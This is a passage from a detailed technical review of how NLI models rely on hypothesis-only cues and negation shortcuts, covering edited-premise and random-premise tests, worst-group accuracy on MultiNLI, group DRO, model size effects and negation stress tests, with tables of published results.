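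Damaged inputs can also push a model towards a single answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*) removed all nouns from MultiNLI pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the same answer to 87 percent of them, up from 52 percent. By raw accuracy, the model kept 22 percent of its advantage over random guessing. Subtracting each answer's average score, to correct for the preferred answer, raised that figure to 49 percent.

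### Premises edited by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger avoided these problems by writing new premises that are ordinary sentences. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara. The hypothesis still contains any cues it had before, but the correct label is now entailment.

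They started from test examples that a weaker model had labelled correctly. The weaker model was either a RoBERTa-base classifier that saw only the hypothesis or a fastText model that saw both sentences as a bag of words and short phrases. Such examples are the most likely to contain cues. For each of the six possible changes of label, they edited 50 SNLI examples, 300 in all. One author edited the examples and the other labelled the results without seeing the old or intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.78. With three equally common labels, this means they chose the same label about 85 percent of the time.

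Another 300 examples came from a related task, defeasible inference, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, "He is browsing a menu" weakens the hypothesis that a man in a restaurant is eating. Here the cues are in the third sentence, so Srikanth and Rudinger kept that sentence fixed and edited the hypothesis.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the original training data for two epochs and tested it on the edited examples, with these results:

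| Original label | New label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76 |
| entailment | contradiction | 76 |
| neutral | entailment | 42 |
| neutral | contradiction | 78 |
| contradiction | entailment | 90 |
| contradiction | neutral | 78 |
| weakener | strengthener | 76 |
| strengthener | weakener | 75 |

RoBERTa averages 73 percent over the six SNLI rows, against 91 percent on SNLI's ordinary test set. The bag-of-words model scored only 16 percent on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3 percent on the others, so simple word patterns could not have produced RoBERTa's scores. But part of the gap between the two models comes from how the examples were selected. Many were included because the bag-of-words model had labelled them correctly before the edit, so it is wrong on those examples whenever it repeats its earlier label.

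The paper's title claims that NLI models can ignore context, but don't. The hypothesis-only classifier labelled 70 percent of SNLI's test examples correctly, so a full-input model could also get many right without the premise. The main evidence that the full-input model did use the premise comes from the edited examples, because a model that used only the hypothesis would have failed nearly all of them. On unedited examples, too, the full-input model was usually more confident in the correct label than the hypothesis-only model was.

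This is good evidence that RoBERTa-base doesn't ignore the premise, but cues may still influence it. Some of the drop from 91 to 73 percent may come from disputable labels or harder sentences, and the study had no comparison set of edited examples without cues. The model scored 42 percent on neutral examples turned into entailments, often still answering "neutral". This may reflect a cue, since a model that treats an added detail as a sign of neutrality would fail when the new premise confirms that detail. Srikanth and Rudinger say that the models overcome artifacts in many cases but not all. The accuracies are also the best of five runs, and all come from one model size.

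Román Jaimes automated the editing. GPT-5-mini rewrote the premises of 468 SNLI validation examples containing strong cue phrases, and two language models had to approve each result. ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder trained on SNLI, labelled 81.6 percent of the original and edited examples correctly, but it got both members right in only 63.5 percent of pairs. It therefore got exactly one right in about 36 percent of pairs and missed both in almost none, as we'd expect from a model that often keeps its answer when the premise changes. It could be keeping its answer because of the cue in the hypothesis, or because the edits altered only a few words and it didn't detect them.

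The only result for larger models is indirect. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on SNLI examples for which people had revised the premise to change the label. In one condition, the prompt included a solved example with the same hypothesis as the test item but the other version of the premise and its label. A model that relied only on the hypothesis might copy that label. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and GPT-3.5's rose from 74 to 90 percent. The example didn't mislead either model, but the test isn't a controlled comparison of model sizes.

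### The attentiveness test

Editing by hand limits the number of examples. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, avoids this by pairing each hypothesis with a premise drawn at random from the same dataset. Unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so a model that answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for the original pair should change its answer. The test leaves out pairs that the model first labelled neutral, because its answer to those should stay the same.

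Let f(p, h) be the model's label for premise p and hypothesis h, and let S be the set of examples that the model first labels entailment or contradiction. Each example i in S receives five random premises, p′ᵢ₁ to p′ᵢ₅. The score is the percentage of changed answers:

attentiveness = 100 × [ Σ_{i ∈ S} Σ_{k=1}^{5} 1( f(p′ᵢₖ, hᵢ) ≠ f(pᵢ, hᵢ) ) ] / (5 · |S|)

The function 1(·) equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't.

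Suppose a model is given the premise about a nurse pouring coffee in a hospital corridor and labels "Nobody is in the corridor" a contradiction, "A person is indoors" an entailment and "The nurse is tired after a long night shift" neutral. The neutral hypothesis is not scored. Each of the other two is then paired with five random premises, such as "The committee will publish its report in May". The model changes its answer to the first hypothesis three times and to the second all five times, so its attentiveness is 100 × (3 + 5) / 10 = 80 percent.

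The method works only if the correct label changes. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 random pairs by hand from each dataset, and the label changed in every pair from MultiNLI, RTE and WANLI. In SNLI, neutral was correct in only 70 percent of pairs. In one case, the random premise was "A man standing in front of a chalkboard points at a drawing" and the hypothesis described a person with a big bag walking over tough terrain. SNLI's conventions treat the man and the person as the same individual, which makes the pair a contradiction. Elazar and colleagues therefore dropped SNLI, so the test has never covered the dataset in which "nobody" most strongly indicates the label.

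### Attentiveness and size after fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned base and large versions of six model families for ten epochs on each dataset. The base versions have roughly 110 to 250 million parameters and the large ones roughly 340 to 800 million. Each cell below gives the base version first. A dash marks a model that did not do significantly better than random guessing on the ordinary task.

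| Family | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | MultiNLI attentiveness (%) | RTE attentiveness (%) | WANLI attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5 / 86.3 | 74.6 / 64.3 | 99.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 99.8 |
| RoBERTa | 86.8 / 90.1 | 73.4 / 69.8 | 99.8 / 100 | 99.5 / 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 90.0 / 91.3 | 78.8 / 68.6 | 97.0 / 100 | 99.5 / 99.4 |
| T5 | 85.8 / 89.3 | 81.3 / 71.5 | 99.4 / 100 | 99.0 / 99.8 |
| T5-1.1 | 60.9 / 90.5 | 46.9 / 79.4 | – / – | – / 99.8 |
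| Flan-T5 | 86.1 / 90.4 | 81.8 / 77.1 | 99.9 / 100 | 99.5 / 99.8 |

On MultiNLI, the larger model in five of the six families was more accurate but 4 to 10 points less attentive to the premise. The exception is T5-1.1, whose base version barely learned the task. That version's accuracy was 60.9 percent, about what the best classifiers reach without any premises.

Differences between the models' sets S don't explain the pattern. When Elazar and colleagues rescored all the models on examples where the models' original predictions agreed, the same five families showed the same drop. But the paper's small error margins reflect only the choice of random premises, not differences between training runs. Even if size had no effect, all five differences would be in the same direction about one time in 16.

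The results on RTE and WANLI don't support a general decline in attentiveness with size. Nearly every model scored above 99 percent on them, and the large versions were, if anything, slightly ahead. These two datasets also have much weaker hypothesis-only cues than MultiNLI. But strong cues don't always lead to low attentiveness, since models trained on reading comprehension scored above 95 percent.

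### Prompted models and the effect of demonstrations

Elazar and colleagues also prompted nine models: four sizes each of T5 and Flan-T5, and the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. They used between zero and three sets of solved examples, or demonstrations, with one example per label in each set. These are the main results on MultiNLI:

| Model | Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
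| GPT-3 | 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3 | 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3 | 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |
| Flan-T5-base | 0 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0 | 86.8 | 94.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 0 | 89.5 | 98.9 |
| T5-base | 0 | 85.6 | 76.6 |
| T5-large | 0 | 89.7 | 72.9 |
| T5-3B | 0 | 91.1 | 70.5 |

Attentiveness rises with size in Flan-T5 but falls in T5, the two families with several sizes. T5's developers had already fine-tuned it on a collection of datasets that includes MultiNLI, and its results look like those of the other fine-tuned models, with higher accuracy and lower attentiveness at larger sizes. Flan-T5's training covered 1,836 tasks with written instructions. When Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-large on MultiNLI alone, its accuracy rose from 86.8 to 90.4 percent but its attentiveness fell from 94.8 to 77.1. The same fine-tuning raised the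 base version's attentiveness from 66.5 to 81.8. So the effect of size depends on how the model learned the task, and it can reverse within one family.

With nine demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 24 points but its attentiveness fell by 31 points. Anyone looking only at test accuracy would have missed this drop. Attentiveness also fell on WANLI, but stayed at or near 100 percent on RTE.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI's labels, which would help it on the original pairs but not on the random ones. Memorisation alone doesn't explain why attentiveness was so high without demonstrations, unless the demonstrations helped the model recognise the dataset. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3 became less likely to treat sentences as unrelated because the two sentences in every demonstration belonged together. A tendency to predict "neutral" could also have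 raised the zero-shot score, because a model with that tendency switches to the label easily.

Adding random pairs labeled neutral to T5-large's training data raised its attentiveness from 71.5 to 99.7 percent and left its accuracy at 89.3 percent. Adding such pairs to GPT-3's demonstrations worked less well. Attentiveness rose from 66.2 to 76.7 percent, but accuracy fell from 77.4 to 66.4 percent. (The 66.2 differs slightly from the figure for nine demonstrations in the table above.) Adding neutral examples with their proper premises raised attentiveness only to 69.3 percent, so the random premises themselves made a difference.

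### What a model can pass without reading the premise properly

T5-large's improvement may be less impressive than it looks. A random premise is usually about a different subject from the hypothesis, and a model can notice that without working out what either sentence implies. Consider three decision rules for the hypothesis "Nobody is in the corridor", which was originally a contradiction:

| New premise | Correct label | Compares the meanings | Uses only "nobody" | Checks the topic, then uses "nobody" |
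|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The committee will publish its report in May" | neutral | neutral | contradiction | neutral |
| "The corridor is empty" | entailment | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |

The rule in the last column passes the random-premise test perfectly, yet it relies on the negation cue whenever the premise is relevant, and only the edited premise reveals this. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a model that relies on shared words could score almost perfectly because random pairs share few of them.

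The test also leaves out cues for the neutral label. If a model answers "neutral" because the hypothesis contains an added detail, the example is not included in S.

The larger models may score lower on random pairs because they rely more on cues, or because they have learned more thoroughly that the premise and hypothesis always belong together. MultiNLI's writers composed every hypothesis with its premise in front of them, so even the neutral pairs share a topic. Both sentences in a random pair are normal, but the combination is unlike anything in training. Either explanation fits the finding that T5-large could learn to handle random pairs with no change in ordinary accuracy.

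Given these differences, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. RoBERTa-base got 73 percent of the edited SNLI examples right and changed its answer for 73 percent of the random MultiNLI pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger took their figure as evidence that the model uses the premise, while Elazar and colleagues took theirs as a sign that it neglects the premise. Both readings are reasonable, because a model that never used the premise would score close to zero on either test, and one that always used it properly should score close to 100, especially when the premise is plainly irrelevant.

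### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either test across several sizes of the models released in 2025 and 2026. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested large decoders with random premises, but its purpose was to study whether they accept a hypothesis because they have seen it in pretraining. More recent work has changed the premise in other ways.

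In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every SNLI premise with "Something is happening". A model that still gives the original label must get it from the hypothesis. They used 276 test-set hypotheses that a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly and 285 from the hard subset. A fine-tuned RoBERTa recovered the original label for 51.4 percent of the first group and 28.1 percent of the second. The 23-point difference suggests that RoBERTa uses some of the same cues as the classifier. The replacement premise is still a sentence, but a model that relies on cues only when the premise is relevant might behave differently with it.

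Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested current models on MultiNLI by deleting the premise, and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without premise − 1/3) / (accuracy with premise − 1/3)

After correction for each model's preferred answers, the figure was 26 percent for GPT-4o, 27 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and 29 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two sizes of OLMo 3 offer the most useful comparison because both were trained on the same data. The 7-billion-parameter version kept 32 percent and the 32-billion version 39 percent, corresponding to accuracies of about 51 and 55 percent.

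Hypothesis cues probably account for part of the performance that remained without the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the examples according to whether a simple hypothesis-only classifier could label them. Removing the premise lowered performance on the examples the classifier could label by 17 points less than on the others in the smaller OLMo model, and by 18 points less in the larger one. The larger model may therefore be slightly better at guessing from the hypothesis alone. A test with edited premises would better show whether it also guesses more from the hypothesis when a relevant premise is present.

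## Accuracy on ordinary examples where negation misleads

MultiNLI contains nearly 7,000 ordinary pairs in which the negation cue points to the wrong label even though no one has edited the premise. In these pairs, the hypothesis has a word such as "never", but the correct label is entailment or neutral. They resemble the rest of the training data more closely than tests that append a negated phrase to a sentence do.

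### The six groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, devised the grouping of examples that most later studies use. They divided examples into six groups by crossing the three labels with whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". MultiNLI's official test labels are not public, so they pooled and shuffled the training and development sets, then used 50 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing. The large test portion leaves enough rare examples to measure accuracy on them.

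| Label | Negation word in hypothesis | Training examples | Share of training data (%) | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | no | 57,498 | 27.9 | 34,597 |
| contradiction | yes | 11,158 | 5.4 | 6,655 |
| entailment | no | 67,376 | 32.7 | 40,496 |
| entailment | yes | 1,521 | 0.7 | 886 |
| neutral | no | 66,630 | 32.3 | 39,930 |
| neutral | yes | 1,992 | 1.0 | 1,148 |

Other shuffles give almost the same proportions. In the training split used in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021), 1,483 of the 205,357 examples are entailments with negation, again about 0.7 percent. In one such pair, the premise is about realising that a lawyer "did not know", and the hypothesis is "he realised that the lawyer had no idea".

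With these four words, 76 percent of the hypotheses containing negation are contradictions, compared with 30 percent of the others. A model that always answered "contradiction" when it saw one of the words, and was otherwise perfect, would get only 1.7 percent of the training examples wrong. Average accuracy would hardly reveal the shortcut. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the six groups:

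worst-group accuracy = min_g (correct answers in group g / examples in group g)

The shortcut model would score zero on this measure. Entailment with negation is the smallest group, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) notes that standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation.

### The dispute over model size

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger models can do worse on rare groups. Their experiments used two datasets of photographs, not text. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 percent of the training images show the bird against its usual background.

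They weighted each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that examples from rare groups counted more. In MultiNLI, this would make an entailed example with negation count 44 times as much as one without. On CelebA, the error rate on the worst group was 25.6 percent for the narrowest network and more than 60 percent for the widest, even though average error fell as the networks grew.

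Their explanation is that a small network can't memorise the rare examples, and upweighting penalises errors on them more heavily, so the network has to learn a rule that works for every group. A large network can apply the shortcut to the common examples and memorise the exceptions, but memorising them doesn't help with new exceptions at test time. Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

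Pham and colleagues trained BERT models of different depths and widths on MultiNLI until they fitted the training data almost completely. They used ordinary training, which treats all examples alike. Worst-group error fell steadily as pretrained models got larger, but size had a negligible effect on models that started from random weights.

The two findings are compatible because the training methods differ. The cue may also matter, since Sagawa and colleagues found in simulations that increasing model size did harm only when the common groups were large enough and the cue was informative enough compared with the real evidence. Negation words appear in 7 percent of MultiNLI's training hypotheses, so a model that relied on them would have to learn another way to label the remaining 93 percent. Neither paper tried upweighting across several sizes of BERT on MultiNLI.

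### Whether BERT memorises the exceptions

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from BERT-tiny to BERT-base, for 20 epochs each. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose by up to 40 points with size. On datasets where the larger models reached 100 percent training accuracy, size added at most 12 points. LaBonte and colleagues link the difference to BERT never fitting MultiNLI's training set perfectly.

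This could matter because a model that has memorised every exception has no training errors left to correct, whereas a model that can't memorise them all may still use extra capacity to learn a better general rule.

Earlier results for BERT-base cast doubt on this explanation. After 20 epochs, the model in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 study correctly labelled 99.9 percent of the training data and 99.9 percent of the worst training group, but its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 65.7 percent. After only three epochs, it had fitted 78.6 percent of the worst training group, yet its worst-group test accuracy was almost the same, at 66.0 percent. Although 99.9 percent still counts as not fitting the data by LaBonte and colleagues' definition, the model had effectively memorised the exceptions, with almost no effect on its accuracy on new ones.

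Incomplete fitting might still explain some of the smaller models' behavior. However, ordinary training puts little pressure on a small model to learn from the 1.7 percent of examples that contradict the cue, because improving on the rest can reduce its average error more.

### Worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy

Larger models are better at NLI, which alone would raise their accuracy in every group. Pham et al. and LaBonte et al. graph their MultiNLI results, but *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) gives exact figures for the same five sizes of BERT, averaged over five runs. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and worst-group error divided by average error.

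| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 64.9 | 19.3 | 45.6 | 2.3 |
| BERT-mini | 72.6 | 40.5 | 32.1 | 2.2 |
| BERT-small | 75.9 | 47.4 | 28.5 | 2.2 |
| BERT-medium | 79.0 | 55.5 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| BERT-base | 82.6 | 64.1 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 45 points from the smallest model to the largest, while average accuracy rises by 18. The gap between them shrinks by more than half, which suggests that larger models rely less on the cue. But at every size, the error rate in the worst group is about twice the overall error rate.

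A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose a model works out the label from both sentences for a share *k* of examples and guesses from the hypothesis for the rest. Its guesses are right for a share *g* of ordinary examples, but always wrong in the worst group, where the cue misleads. Then:

average accuracy = k + (1 − k) · g

worst-group accuracy = k

worst-group error / average error = (1 − k) / [(1 − k)(1 − g)] = 1 / (1 − g)

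The ratio doesn't depend on *k*. If *g* is 0.54, roughly what fastText scored on MultiNLI's hypotheses alone, the ratio is 2.2 at every size. BERT's results therefore fit a model that falls back on the same shortcut less often as it grows, with *k* rising from 19 to 64 percent. Harder sentences or wrong labels in the rare groups could also raise the error rate there, so the results don't prove this explanation.

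Weakening BERT-base in other ways has similar effects. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied increasing amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that limits what a model can fit. One setting reduced BERT-base to 74.5 percent accuracy on average and 43.0 percent in the worst group, between BERT-mini and BERT-small on both measures. Gee and colleagues removed attention heads from BERT-base, leaving 87 million parameters, and got 78.8 percent on average and 52.6 percent in the worst group. BERT-medium scores slightly higher on both measures with less than half as many parameters.

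Worst-group accuracy doesn't follow average accuracy exactly. When Gee and colleagues rounded BERT-base's weights to 8-bit integers after fine-tuning, average accuracy fell to 76.7 percent, below BERT-medium's, but worst-group accuracy was 58.5 percent, three points above BERT-medium's. Still, worst-group accuracy seems to follow overall task performance more closely than parameter count.

### Removing one label from the task

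Gee and colleagues also trained the same models on versions of MultiNLI with only two of the three labels. They did this to study task difficulty, but the results also help separate the effect of the negation cue from the difficulty of sentences with negation. If the sentences are hard in themselves, models should do badly on them whichever labels remain, but if the errors come from associating negation with contradiction, removing contradictions should remove most of the errors.

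| Model | Contradiction or neutral: average / worst group (%) | Entailment or neutral: average / worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 73.3 / 14.1 | 77.6 / 68.4 |
| BERT-mini | 78.0 / 42.5 | 82.8 / 80.4 |
| BERT-small | 80.9 / 51.1 | 84.2 / 82.6 |
| BERT-medium | 83.4 / 57.8 | 85.8 / 81.6 |
| BERT-base | 86.7 / 67.8 | 87.7 / 84.5 |

When the choice is between entailment and neutral, negation words are split fairly evenly between the two labels, and the gap is below five points for every model except BERT-tiny. When the choice is between contradiction and neutral, about 85 percent of the training hypotheses with negation are contradictions, and the gap ranges from 19 points for BERT-base to 59 for BERT-tiny.

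This supports the view that the cue causes much of the worst-group error. The difficulty of the examples may still contribute, because deciding whether a negated sentence contradicts the premise or merely goes beyond it requires working out exactly what the sentence denies. A rougher comparison may be enough to choose between entailment and neutral.

### Larger encoders

Izmailov and colleagues extended the comparison to BERT-large and to two sizes of DeBERTa, a later encoder with a different attention mechanism. They also trained BERT-base from random weights. The gap and error ratio are again calculated from the published accuracies.

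| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 59.1 | 26.0 | 33.1 | 1.8 | 45.4 |
| BERT-base | 82.3 | 66.1 | 16.2 | 1.9 | 73.8 |
| BERT-large | 84.6 | 70.6 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.9 | 80.4 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.2 | 81.2 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 84.8 |

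Size alone makes little difference to the gap, which falls by two points from BERT-base to BERT-large and rises by half a point from DeBERTa-base to DeBERTa-large. Switching from BERT-base to DeBERTa-base nearly halves the gap. Pretraining has the largest effect, adding 40 points to BERT-base's worst-group accuracy with no change in size. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that size helps only pretrained models.

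For the last column, Izmailov and colleagues tested what each fine-tuned model had learned internally by retraining only its final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a label. They used validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group. BERT-base gained 7.7 points on the worst group, so its features already contained information that the original final layer had not used well. DeBERTa-base gained only 1.9 points and DeBERTa-large 3.6. In these stronger models, less of the remaining error comes from how the final layer weighs the features.

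They also trained a simple classifier to detect from the features whether the hypothesis contained one of the four negation words. Its worst-group accuracy was 79 to 84 percent for the two BERT models and DeBERTa-base, but 68 percent for DeBERTa-large. The negation words were therefore hardest to detect from the largest model's features, although one model is not enough to establish a trend.

### Size compared with training against the cue

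Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper introduced the six groups in order to test a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are). Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: min_θ E[loss(θ)]

group DRO: min_θ max_g E[loss(θ) | group g]

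Pham and colleagues compare 67.5 percent worst-group accuracy for ordinary BERT with 77.7 percent for group DRO. They took the second figure from the 2019 paper, so the 10-point difference also reflects differences between the two studies. Within the 2019 study, which used the same hyperparameter search for both methods, group DRO raised BERT-base's worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 77.7 percent and lowered its average accuracy from 82.8 to 81.4 percent. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy fell from 16.4 points to 3.7, and the error ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.2. None of the increases in model size described above lowered the ratio that far.

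The gain may be smaller than Sagawa and colleagues found. Izmailov and colleagues reran group DRO and reached 73.5 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 67.5 for ordinary training. Simple upweighting lowered worst-group accuracy in both studies, to 64.8 percent in Sagawa and colleagues' and 62.0 in Izmailov and colleagues'. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting made the model concentrate on the rarest group at the expense of others.

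Worst-group accuracy and the gap favor different models. DeBERTa-base with ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 80.4 percent, higher than that of BERT-base with group DRO, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants fewer mistakes on these examples. But its gap is more than twice as large, so misleading negation still makes errors much more likely than usual. Group DRO requires researchers to name the cue in advance and mark every training example for it, which they can't do for cues they haven't discovered.

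### Word lists, small groups and wrong labels

The standard list of four negation words omits "not" and its contractions. For example, Izmailov and colleagues illustrate contradictions without negation with the hypothesis "he sat the entire time and didn't move". Many hypotheses in the groups labeled negation-free therefore contain negation, and worst-group accuracy does not directly measure how models handle the most common negation cue.

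In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) used 17 words to identify negation, with additions including "not", "none", "only" and "failed". Their BERT-base scored 84.9 percent on average and 72.0 percent in the worst group, which was again neutral examples with negation. The 13-point gap is smaller than in the studies that used four words, but the longer list may not be the reason, because they also trained on MultiNLI's full training set, which has nearly twice as many examples.

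Small test groups are another problem, especially in MultiNLI's ordinary development set. *UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 62.1 percent for BERT and 71.3 percent for RoBERTa on the matched part of that set. The worst group has only 87 examples, so the difference is eight correct answers, 54 against 62. The larger test split has 1,148 neutral examples with negation, which gives a standard error of a little over one point. Even there, the 0.8-point difference between DeBERTa-base and DeBERTa-large could easily be chance.

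Wrong labels also affect rare groups more than common ones. Contradictions with negation outnumber neutral examples with negation by more than five to one. If annotators had wrongly marked 2 percent of those contradictions as neutral, about 220 of the 1,992 neutral training examples with negation would be mislabeled. With the same proportion of wrong labels in the test set, a perfect model would score about 89 percent on that group.

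Nobody has measured how often the labels in that group are wrong, but Chen and colleagues checked 200 training examples from MultiNLI. They found ten wrong labels among the 100 that an automatic method had flagged as unusual and four among the 100 that it had not. One of the mislabeled examples is marked as entailment, although the premise reports that no promising treatments exist and the hypothesis has the same person asserting that effective ones do. Some of the strongest models' remaining error may therefore come from wrong labels.

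These comparisons also cover only fairly small models. The largest is DeBERTa-large, with about 400 million parameters, and no comparison includes a decoder fine-tuned on MultiNLI. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the decoder GPT-2 on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, where the cue is a mention of a demographic group. GPT-2 did much worse on the worst group than most of the encoders tested. That result may not carry over to NLI, because model size has a different effect on CivilComments. In Gee and colleagues' experiments on that dataset, BERT-tiny's worst-group accuracy was 54.3 percent, slightly above BERT-base's 52.2 percent.

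## Tests built around negation

A model can mishandle negation in two opposite ways. It may treat "not" as a sign of contradiction whatever the premise says, a shortcut that annotation artifacts encourage. Or it may give "not" too little weight and answer as if the word were missing. The table shows how a model with each error, but no others, would label three pairs.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | "Not" means contradiction | Ignores "not" |
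|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse is holding a coffee" | "The nurse is not holding a coffee" | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| "The nurse is not holding a drink" | "The nurse is not holding a coffee" | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| "The nurse is sitting down" | "The nurse is not standing" | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |

In the last pair, both rules give the same wrong answer, so we can't tell the cause from the error alone. Some of the entailed examples with negation in MultiNLI's rare groups are probably like this. A single accuracy for "negation" combines the two errors, so it can stay flat while one shrinks and the other grows.

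### A harmless clause that contains "not"

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted 100 errors that a leading recurrent network had made on MultiNLI and traced 13 of them to words such as "no" and "not". In one, the model answered "contradiction" when the premise was that enthusiasm for a Broadway show was dwindling and the hypothesis was that audiences no longer attended it enthusiastically.

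To test for this error on a large scale, they added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis of every example in MultiNLI's development set. The added clause is true in any situation, so the correct label stays the same:

(p ⇒ h) ⇔ (p ⇒ (h ∧ True))

A model that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction should fail on most entailed and neutral examples once "and false is not true" is added to the hypothesis. But the phrase is also a strange way to end a sentence, and a model might fail for that reason alone. Another test in the same collection can serve as a control because it adds "and true is true", which is just as pointless but contains no negation. Naik and colleagues call this the word-overlap test because the extra words lower the proportion of the hypothesis that also appears in the premise. When three annotators judged pairs from this test, 91 percent of the labels matched the original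 ones.

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran both tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. The table gives accuracy on the matched development set, with three of Naik and colleagues' older models for comparison.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | "and true is true" (%) | "and false is not true" (%) |
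|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |
| Simple recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Stacked recurrent network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| XLNet-large | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 |

The negated clause lowers the three pretrained models' scores by about 30 points each. However, the control accounts for 86 percent of BERT's drop, 83 percent of RoBERTa's and 62 percent of XLNet's. The negation itself could account for at most the remaining 4 to 11 points, and even those might come from the word "false" or the different wording.

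### Where the wrong answers go

The direction of the errors also casts doubt on the test. If the negation cue caused them, models should answer "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found no such increase in their recurrent models. The models answered "neutral" too often instead, probably because the extra words made the two sentences look less alike.

Aspillaga and colleagues found the same in two of the three pretrained models. BERT labelled 93 percent of the entailed examples neutral, and XLNet 91 percent. (Aspillaga and colleagues don't say what these percentages are shares of, but if they were shares of all errors, the mislabelled entailments would outnumber the entailed examples in the set.) About 35 percent of the examples are entailments, so this mistake accounts for about 33 of BERT's 43 percentage points of error. The other 10 points are fewer than the 14 that BERT loses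 on unaltered examples, so it can have given few, if any, extra answers of "contradiction". RoBERTa made a different mistake, labelling 85 percent of the neutral examples as entailments.

Other results also suggest that odd text confuses the models. Adding five copies of "and true is true" to the end of the premise lowered the pretrained models' accuracy by only about two points. When Aspillaga and colleagues added the clause to the hypothesis instead, one copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies restored almost all of it. A model that merely counted shared words should have got worse with each copy.

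*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tried the test on a classifier with hand-made features for negation words and word overlap. The classifier's accuracy fell little, although it should have fallen sharply because those features are the cues that the test targets. The paper suggests that the added phrases affect models in some other way.

Training on the added clause can teach a model to disregard that clause but not similar ones. Naik and colleagues retrained the simple recurrent network on data that included the "false is not true" clause. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent, but it scored only 49.0 percent when the clause was "green is not red". *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) turned this kind of retraining into a diagnostic method. If a few examples from a challenge set are enough to restore a model's accuracy,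 the training data probably lacked such examples, and the model was capable of learning from them.

The test is also limited to the word "not", so *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) added versions with other words associated with contradiction. The paper's list of such words includes "no" and "never".

### Stress-test scores and model size

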